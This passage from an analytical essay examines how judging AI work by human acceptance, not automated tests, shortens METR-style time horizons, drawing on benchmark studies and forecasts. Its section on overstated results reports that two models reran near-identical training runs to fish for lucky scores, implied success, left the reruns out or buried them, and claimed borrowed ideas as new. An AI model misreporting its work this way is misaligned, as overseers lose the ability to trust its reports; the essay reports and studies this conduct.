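Such comparisons may still put models in the right order. In *Correct Looks Better* (2026), Remeli and Hardt found that rankings from pairwise comparisons agreed strongly with accuracy rankings on tasks with known answers. But the order could be the same whether all of the models' work was acceptable or none of it was. AA-Briefcase, another benchmark from Artificial Analysis, uses pass-or-fail items to check whether the model followed instructions and reached the right conclusions, and pairwise comparisons to judge the analysis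 and presentation.

### Whether a client would accept the work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measured acceptance directly. It used 240 real projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compared each AI deliverable with the professional's and judged whether it satisfied the brief equally well and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The majority verdict decided the result.

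The researchers first tried a separate rubric for each project, but gave this up because a deliverable could meet the listed requirements and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. For example, a web game might have every requested feature but look amateurish.

The best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). GPT-5 completed 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. These scores are from October 2025, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do. The reasons for rejection are still useful for understanding automated checks.

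| Fault | Share of AI deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | Empty files |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

A program can detect an empty file or a video that is too short much more easily than a bad drawing. A format check that caught every corrupted file and every incomplete deliverable would still have passed at least 47% of the deliverables, because those two faults affected at most 53%. Evaluators accepted no more than 2.5% of the deliverables from any agent.

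GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval but an acceptance rate of 1.7% on the freelance projects. These projects are longer and include much more design, video and 3D work, where agents often could not check their own output. Win rates on GDPval also fell as assignments got longer. A stricter standard is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, since many deliverables that lost on GDPval were still usable.

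Newer models have also fallen short on office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own jobs at Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The test included 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. Hong found in a November update, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), that none of six models met the standard for employees.

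Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the test will continue to show a gap even as AI takes over more of the work.

### Two research papers rejected by the original authors

Research is harder to check because nobody can write a rubric for an answer that is still unknown. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore took their questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors to write its own paper on each question. Researchers who wrote the original papers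 then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

One question was whether researchers can describe a language model's personality traits as positions in a space and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that alerts users when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data.

The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. People stepped in only to fix the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite. The reviewers scored the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1, both clear rejections.

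The reviewers objected mainly to the reasoning. In the personality paper, the traits looked hand-picked, one measure was possibly circular, and the results seemed to depend on choices made after the fact. In the alarm paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent's alternative method scored 0.76 on synthetic data but 0.60 on real data, and guessing would score 0.5. Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow, but the literature reviews impressed them, and they thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

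A format check would also have rejected both papers, because they ran over the nine-page limit. But the agents could have passed that check by cutting a page, without resolving any of the reviewers' objections.

AI reviewers were more informative. The agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the human reviewers' objections, including the one about hand-picked traits. But it mixed serious faults with minor ones and usually returned a "weak reject", a milder verdict than the human reviewers gave. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were poor, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the stricter AI reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything.

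The agents mostly answered criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers more accurate but no more interesting. They also ignored instructions that might have helped. Kirgis and colleagues asked for a long period of exploration, but the agent studying the personality question planned 42 hours and settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half their model budget unspent. So clearer instructions alone probably would not have fixed these problems, although the requirement to submit a paper may have pushed the agent studying the alarm question towards a weak negative result.

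The study covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and could compare them with their own approaches. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software, the agent made many of the same mistakes, though it did find a real dataset.

### Overstated results and hidden errors

Kirgis and colleagues found no misreported results in the two final papers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test from October 2026 in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method that improved on a strong existing one. Owen and Bye compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real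 improvement.

Both models implied in their reports that they had succeeded. When progress stalled, they had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Both reports also presented borrowed ideas as new.

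Owen and Bye say that the reports were not directly untrue. The reports would have passed a format check, and measuring the chosen checkpoint again might well have confirmed its score. To detect the problem, a reviewer would have to read the record of the runs or retrain the method several times. The agents in the Kirgis study had no single score to beat, which may be one reason their papers did not have this problem.

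An honest mistake can be just as hard to spot. In one of Epoch AI's work tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If the report failed only one of 20 equally weighted rubric items because of this error, it would still score 95%, even though its main conclusion would be wrong.

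Rubrics for code can make such an item a blocker, because the maintainer who writes it already knows a correct solution. In open-ended research, nobody can list in advance the errors in an experiment the agent hasn't designed yet. Hidden errors in code can be serious too, but users are likely to encounter some of them when they run the program, while people who read a report rarely repeat the experiment.

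### How much experts disagree

Experts seem to disagree more about documents and research than about code. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. That gives a golden baseline of about 50%, compared with 68% for the merged patches in METR's study. Part of the difference comes from the conference's selectivity, since these figures imply that it accepted only about a quarter of submissions. When comparing two pieces of work, professionals agreed 71% of the time on GDPval, while Surge AI's two engineers preferred the same code in 14 of 15 pairs, a very small sample.

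| Judgment | Agreement | Agreement by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval, better document: two professionals | 70.8% | 50% |
| GDPval, better document: professional and AI grader | 65.7% | 50% |
| Remote Labor Index, better of two AI deliverables | 56.9% | 33% |
| NeurIPS, accept or reject: two committees | about 75% | about 63% |
| Remote Labor Index, accept or reject | 94.4% | about 94% |

For accept-or-reject decisions, the last column assumes that judges choose at random but accept a realistic share of the work (25% at NeurIPS and 3% on the Remote Labor Index). The 94.4% agreement on the Remote Labor Index is therefore much less impressive than it looks, because evaluators who reject nearly everything will nearly always agree, whether or not they would agree about borderline work. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI deliverables become more complex.

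The Remote Labor Index has no golden baseline. The researchers could get one by giving the same briefs to a second group of freelancers and mixing their work in with the AI deliverables. Correcting for that baseline would make little difference for an agent that completes 2.5% of projects, but more for a stronger one.

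## How much shorter time horizons become when acceptance is the standard

Most forecasts of AI progress extrapolate the length of tasks AI can do, so forecasters have to convert an acceptance rate into a task length before they can use it. METR did this in an appendix to its maintainer study. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 50% time horizon fell from about 50 minutes to 8 when the standard changed from passing automated tests to being accepted by maintainers. The size of that drop depends heavily on the shape of the curve METR fits to a model's results.

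### The curve behind a time horizon

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's curve in a form that is easy to work with. The chance P that a model succeeds on a task that takes a person t minutes is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b·log2 t)))

A more capable model has a higher a. The slope b controls how fast success falls with length. Each doubling of the task length lowers the log-odds of success, ln(P / (1 − P)), by b. The log-odds are zero when P is 50%, which happens when b·log2 t equals a, so the 50% time horizon is

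T50 = 2^(a/b)

A model's slope, b, can be calculated from its 50% and 80% time horizons. The log-odds of success are 0 at 50% and ln 4, or 1.39, at 80%, so b is 1.39 divided by the number of doublings between the two horizons. *tdko's Shortform*, by tdo (2025), lists GPT-5's horizons on METR's original tasks as 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, so its slope is 0.56. *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, by METR (2026), lists Claude Opus 4.6's as about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, so its slope is 0.41.

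### METR's horizons under the two standards

METR fitted one curve to the test results on the 95 SWE-bench issues and another to the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Horizon if tests decide | Horizon if maintainers decide | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min | 5 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 min | 4 min | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min | 20 |
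| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 min | 8 min | 6 |

METR describes the result for Claude 4.5 Sonnet as roughly a sevenfold overstatement, although the rounded minutes give 6.25. The geometric mean of the five ratios is 6.4, so sevenfold is a fair summary, but it hides a range from 2 to 20. (METR's chart gives the average difference as 27.5 hours. That must mean minutes, since the differences in the table average 27 minutes.)

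The task lengths behind these numbers are coarse. Annotators sorted the tasks into ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and METR replaced each range with its geometric mean, 30 minutes for that range. The shortest range covers everything under 15 minutes, so a two-minute task and a ten-minute task count as the same length. All five maintainer horizons fall inside this range. The horizons in the third column therefore come from extending a curve that METR fitted mostly to longer tasks, and METR warns that this makes them less stable than its usual estimates.

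Horizons this short may also be less informative than they appear. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models from METR's main suite and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes a person. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. If the same is true of SWE-bench, a small loss of accepted work could cut a horizon from 30 minutes to 3 but would have much less effect on a horizon of several hours.

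### Whether the golden baseline was applied

METR does not mention the golden baseline in its horizon appendix, so it may have used unadjusted acceptance decisions. With a baseline of 68%, a raw acceptance rate of 34% counts as 50% after adjustment. If METR did use unadjusted decisions and the slope is 0.4, maintainers would accept 34% of the work on tasks about three times as long as those where they accept 50%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's adjusted horizon would then be about 25 minutes, which is half its test-based horizon rather than a sixth.

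A rough check suggests that METR did apply the baseline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 32% of the issues and had a test-based horizon of 4 minutes, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed on 66% and had a horizon of 50 minutes. A curve with a slope b of about 0.39 and a typical issue length of about 15 minutes fits both models. On that curve, the maintainer horizons, which average about 4 minutes, correspond to an acceptance rate of 31%. The actual acceptance rate averaged about 32% with the baseline and 21% without it. The check is not conclusive, because the unadjusted rates could produce the same horizons if acceptance falls more steeply with issue length than test success does.

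### Why the trend estimate is unusable

A line fitted to the rounded horizons in the table implies that they double about every 4 months when the standard is passing tests and about every 15 months when it is acceptance by maintainers. If that difference were real, the gap between the two horizons would be widening quickly. METR estimates the difference in doubling times at 9.8 months, but the 95% confidence interval is wide: the acceptance horizon could take anywhere from 2 months less to 158 months longer to double.

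The interval is so wide because doubling time is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so if growth might be close to zero, the doubling time might be almost infinite. The estimate also changes greatly when a single model is removed. The maintainer horizons double about every 8 months without GPT-5, but shrink over time without Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR says it is hard to take the interval seriously, and draws a confident conclusion only about the level of the horizons.

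### Why losing some accepted work costs so much length

Suppose maintainers accept the same share q of a model's passing work at every task length. The model's chance of producing accepted work is then q·P(t), and its new horizon is the length at which this equals one half:

q·P(t) = 1/2, so P(t) = 1/(2q)

At that point the log-odds of passing the tests are −ln(2q − 1). Setting this equal to a − b·log2 t and solving for t gives

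new horizon = T50 × 2^(ln(2q − 1)/b)

For example, if maintainers accept 70% of passing work, the model must pass the tests 71% of the time to have half its work accepted. That requires log-odds of 0.92 instead of zero. With a slope of 0.6, the tasks must be 1.5 doublings shorter, which divides the horizon by 2.9. With a slope of 0.3, they must be three doublings shorter, which divides it by about 8. These values are illustrative, not measured, and the table gives more examples.

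| Share of passing work accepted | Horizon divided by (b = 0.6) | (b = 0.4) | (b = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 2.9 | 4.9 | 8.3 |
| 60% | 6.4 | 16 | 41 |
| 50% or less | no horizon | no horizon | no horizon |

If maintainers accept only half of the work that passes tests, a model's acceptance rate can't exceed 50%. The rate approaches 50% as tasks get shorter but never reaches it, so the model has no 50% time horizon. For the same reason, it has no 80% horizon if maintainers accept 80% or less of passing work.

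The discount depends on the slope as well as the acceptance rate, so both deserve equal scrutiny. METR found that occasional failures on very easy tasks make its curves too shallow. When it recalculated the curve as if Claude Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. These changes raise the slope from about 0.4 to about 0.65. At an acceptance share of 70%, the discount then shrinks from almost fivefold to less than threefold.

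METR's data do not fit the constant-share formula well. After the baseline adjustment, maintainers accepted about 57% of the passing patches. With a slope of 0.4, the formula would divide the horizons by 30, far more than the six or seven that METR found. The results differ because METR fitted a separate curve to the maintainers' decisions, and a curve of this form always approaches 100% on very short tasks. METR's method therefore implies that maintainers accept nearly all the work on trivial tasks, while the formula implies that they reject 43% of passing patches even on these tasks. METR's assumption seems more natural, since a one-line fix leaves little to object to, but SWE-bench has too little detail on short tasks to test it.

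### From a factor to a number of months

If test-based horizons grow exponentially and acceptance-based horizons stay shorter by a constant factor, acceptance-based horizons reach any given length after a fixed delay. A sevenfold gap is about 2.8 doublings (log2 7), so the delay is about 2.8 times the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Delay from a sevenfold gap |
|---|---|
| 7 months (trend since 2019) | 20 months |
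| 131 days (since 2023) | 12 months |
| 4 months | 11 months |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 8 months |

The three dated trends come from the January 2026 release of Time Horizon 1.1, METR's current task suite. To cover the years before 2023, METR (2026) combined new results with older ones. The faster AI improves, the less a given gap matters to a forecast, because the next models make up for the shorter time horizon sooner.

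The delay is constant only if both horizons double at the same pace. Suppose test-based horizons double every 4 months. They will be 16 times as long as today after four doublings, or 16 months. The horizon for accepted work starts at one-seventh of the length, so it needs 6.8 doublings to reach that same level.

| Doubling time for accepted work | Months to reach the milestone | Delay behind the tests |
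|---|---|---|
| 5 months (gap widens) | 34 | 18 |
| 4 months (gap constant) | 27 | 11 |
| 3.5 months (gap narrows) | 24 | 8 |

Even in the last row, the gap would take about six and a half years to vanish. Joel Becker's argument that fast progress soon closes a two- to tenfold gap makes most sense if it means catching up with today's test-based horizon, which will have grown by then. With the 15-month doubling time from METR's five points, taken at face value, the milestone would be more than eight years away, so the lack of a usable trend estimate seriously hampers forecasting.

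### Applying the factor to METR's main tasks

The best-known forecasts use METR's main task suite, where horizons are much longer than on SWE-bench. In the January release, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, Claude 4 Opus 101 minutes, GPT-5 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 320 minutes. GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes on the older set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the suite had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

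On November 20, 2026, METR published new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, a sevenfold gap is a delay of 10 months. Dividing a 40-hour week by seven gives just under six hours, close to the test-based horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

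Dividing the time horizon by seven is disputed. Many of METR's tasks give a reviewer fewer reasons to reject the work than a pull request does. If the task is to train a classifier to a given accuracy, the score measures most of what the client wants. Reviewers may accept close to 100% of the passing work on such tasks, so the time horizon would need almost no discount.

A stricter standard would also change the human times. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR times people until their work passes the same automated scorer that grades the agents. If people also had to satisfy a maintainer, they would take longer, and each task would count as a longer one. If the extra work added 50% to every human time, the acceptance-based horizons would grow by 50%, and a sevenfold discount would become 4.7-fold. Becker's developer trial gives some reason to expect such an effect, because changes merged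 into the projects it studied needed documentation and tests as well as working code.

Critics of METR's graph think the discount should be larger. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR itself lists automatic scoring as one way its tasks differ from real work. In METR's original paper, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin also argues that the human times are inflated. On issues from METR's own code, METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast as the contractors who supplied the human times. A forecaster comparing an agent with an experienced insider would need a further discount for this difference in speed.

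That second discount is separate from the one for acceptance. SWE-bench's task lengths are annotators' estimates of how long an experienced engineer would take, while METR mostly timed people who were new to the task. This probably helps explain why GPT-5's horizon is 39 minutes on SWE-bench and 214 minutes on the main suite, even though tests determine success on both. The maintainers' sevenfold factor compares two standards on the same tasks with the same estimated times, so it does not include the effect of inexperience.

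No discount factor makes sense for work where experts reject everything models produce, because the acceptance share is zero and there is no 50% horizon to shorten. In one of the judgment-based tasks in METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Likewise, none of the reviewed pull requests for METR's 18 open-source issues was mergeable. The same model can have a time horizon of a work week on checkable tasks and no measurable horizon on some judgment tasks.

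### Whether an error in the level spoils the trend

METR's defenders often reply that errors in the measured time horizons matter little if the trend is right. METR argued in its original paper that even if its measurements were off by a factor of ten, it would still forecast that agents will do days or weeks of software work within a decade. If time horizons double every seven months, a tenfold error delays the forecast by 23 months, so the reply is sound if the error stays constant.

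Witkin answers that the errors are unlikely to be constant. If experts would finish the long tasks much faster than METR's contractors did, but the short tasks at about the same speed, the true range of task lengths is narrower than METR's. Horizons would then be growing more slowly.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the human completion times to allow for failed attempts, small samples and guesswork. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The data did not allow a test of whether METR had used more skilled people on harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. The reanalysis also kept METR's automated scoring, so it did not test whether acceptance improves as fast as test success.

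### Forecasts that add a gap

AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is a prominent forecast that explicitly allows for the gap. One version of its timelines model estimates when AI will master RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, then adds time for the ways real research engineering differs from the benchmark, such as larger codebases and the lack of ready-made feedback. This lets readers argue about each difference separately. But the size of a gap in months depends on the assumed pace of progress. The same sevenfold gap takes 20 months to close at one of METR's doubling times and 8 at another.

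Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters have greatly underestimated the gap. He compares their forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% success, horizons estimated for the same models from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The AI 2027 scenario's forecast is more than 100 times too high on the same comparison. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied, so the gap is widening by this measure.

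Much of the 33-fold figure may come from the choice of 80% success. With a slope of 0.4, rejecting about 17% of the work that passes METR's scorer is enough to divide the 80% horizon by 33, but would only halve the 50% horizon. A similar drop would occur if one real task in six were impossible for any model, and Naam's post responds to an objection about impossible tasks. His comparison also uses estimates converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, because METR had not measured all of the models. The data still give good reason to doubt that agents are reliable on day-long tasks inside AI companies, but they do not imply a 33-fold reduction at every level of reliability.

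Other evidence suggests that the cautious forecasts were wrong. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. By November the best models had reached roughly 40 hours. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow to a seven-month doubling time by the end of that year, but it has not slowed that much. Both forecasts were about test-based horizons, so neither is evidence about how much to discount those horizons for acceptance. Cotra's forecast was also too low by a factor of only about 1.7, much smaller than a sevenfold gap.

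AI's effect on research can also be estimated without measuring how much finished work people accept. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and Mowshowitz puts this several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. By contrast, *METR Time Horizons* had guessed that AI would double the pace of companies' research in early 2028, when horizons reached six months. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic's internal models are stronger than public ones. The evidence is also hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

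AI 2027 seems to overestimate the length of tasks AI can do reliably and, if METR is right, to slightly underestimate the speed of research. A discount that corrects the first forecast would make the second less accurate.

### Reasons to use a smaller discount

The maintainers judged first drafts, and one round of comments might reverse many of their rejections. If it reversed half of them, the share of passing patches that maintainers accept would rise from 57% to about 79%. With a slope of 0.4, the constant-share formula would then divide the horizon by 2.6 instead of 30. Shifting METR's kind of curve to match the higher acceptance rate would divide it by about 2.4. But feedback takes a reviewer's time, so a horizon measured this way would no longer describe work that the agent does alone.

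Quick repair supports a smaller discount in a different way. A patch that needs 20 minutes of work counts as a failure in a time horizon but may still save a developer an hour. In the comments on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, someone replying about the difficulty of designing longer tasks says that speedup matters more than the time horizon for AI's effects. Speedup is harder to measure. In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that measuring it requires data on how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand. Such data could also lead to a larger discount, because reading a bad patch takes time even when the developer throws it away.

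The standard for acceptance may change if agents come to maintain the code. METR's maintainers rejected many patches for poor quality alone, but the experiments on later maintenance found little sign that such faults hinder the next agent, at least over one or two tasks. A company whose agents write and maintain everything might reasonably stop enforcing conventions meant for human readers, though it would still have to reject code that does the wrong thing.

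The audits give a rough lower limit on the discount. They found that 11 to 20% of test-passing patches were functionally wrong, so at most 80 to 89% deserved acceptance. With those shares and a slope of 0.4, test-based horizons would be 1.5 to 2.4 times too long. If horizons double every 3.6 months, acceptance-based horizons would lag behind test-based ones by about two to five months. This estimate assumes that the error rate is the same for long tasks as for SWE-bench's short ones. Longer tasks offer more chances for a hidden error, so the lower limit for week-long work could be much higher.
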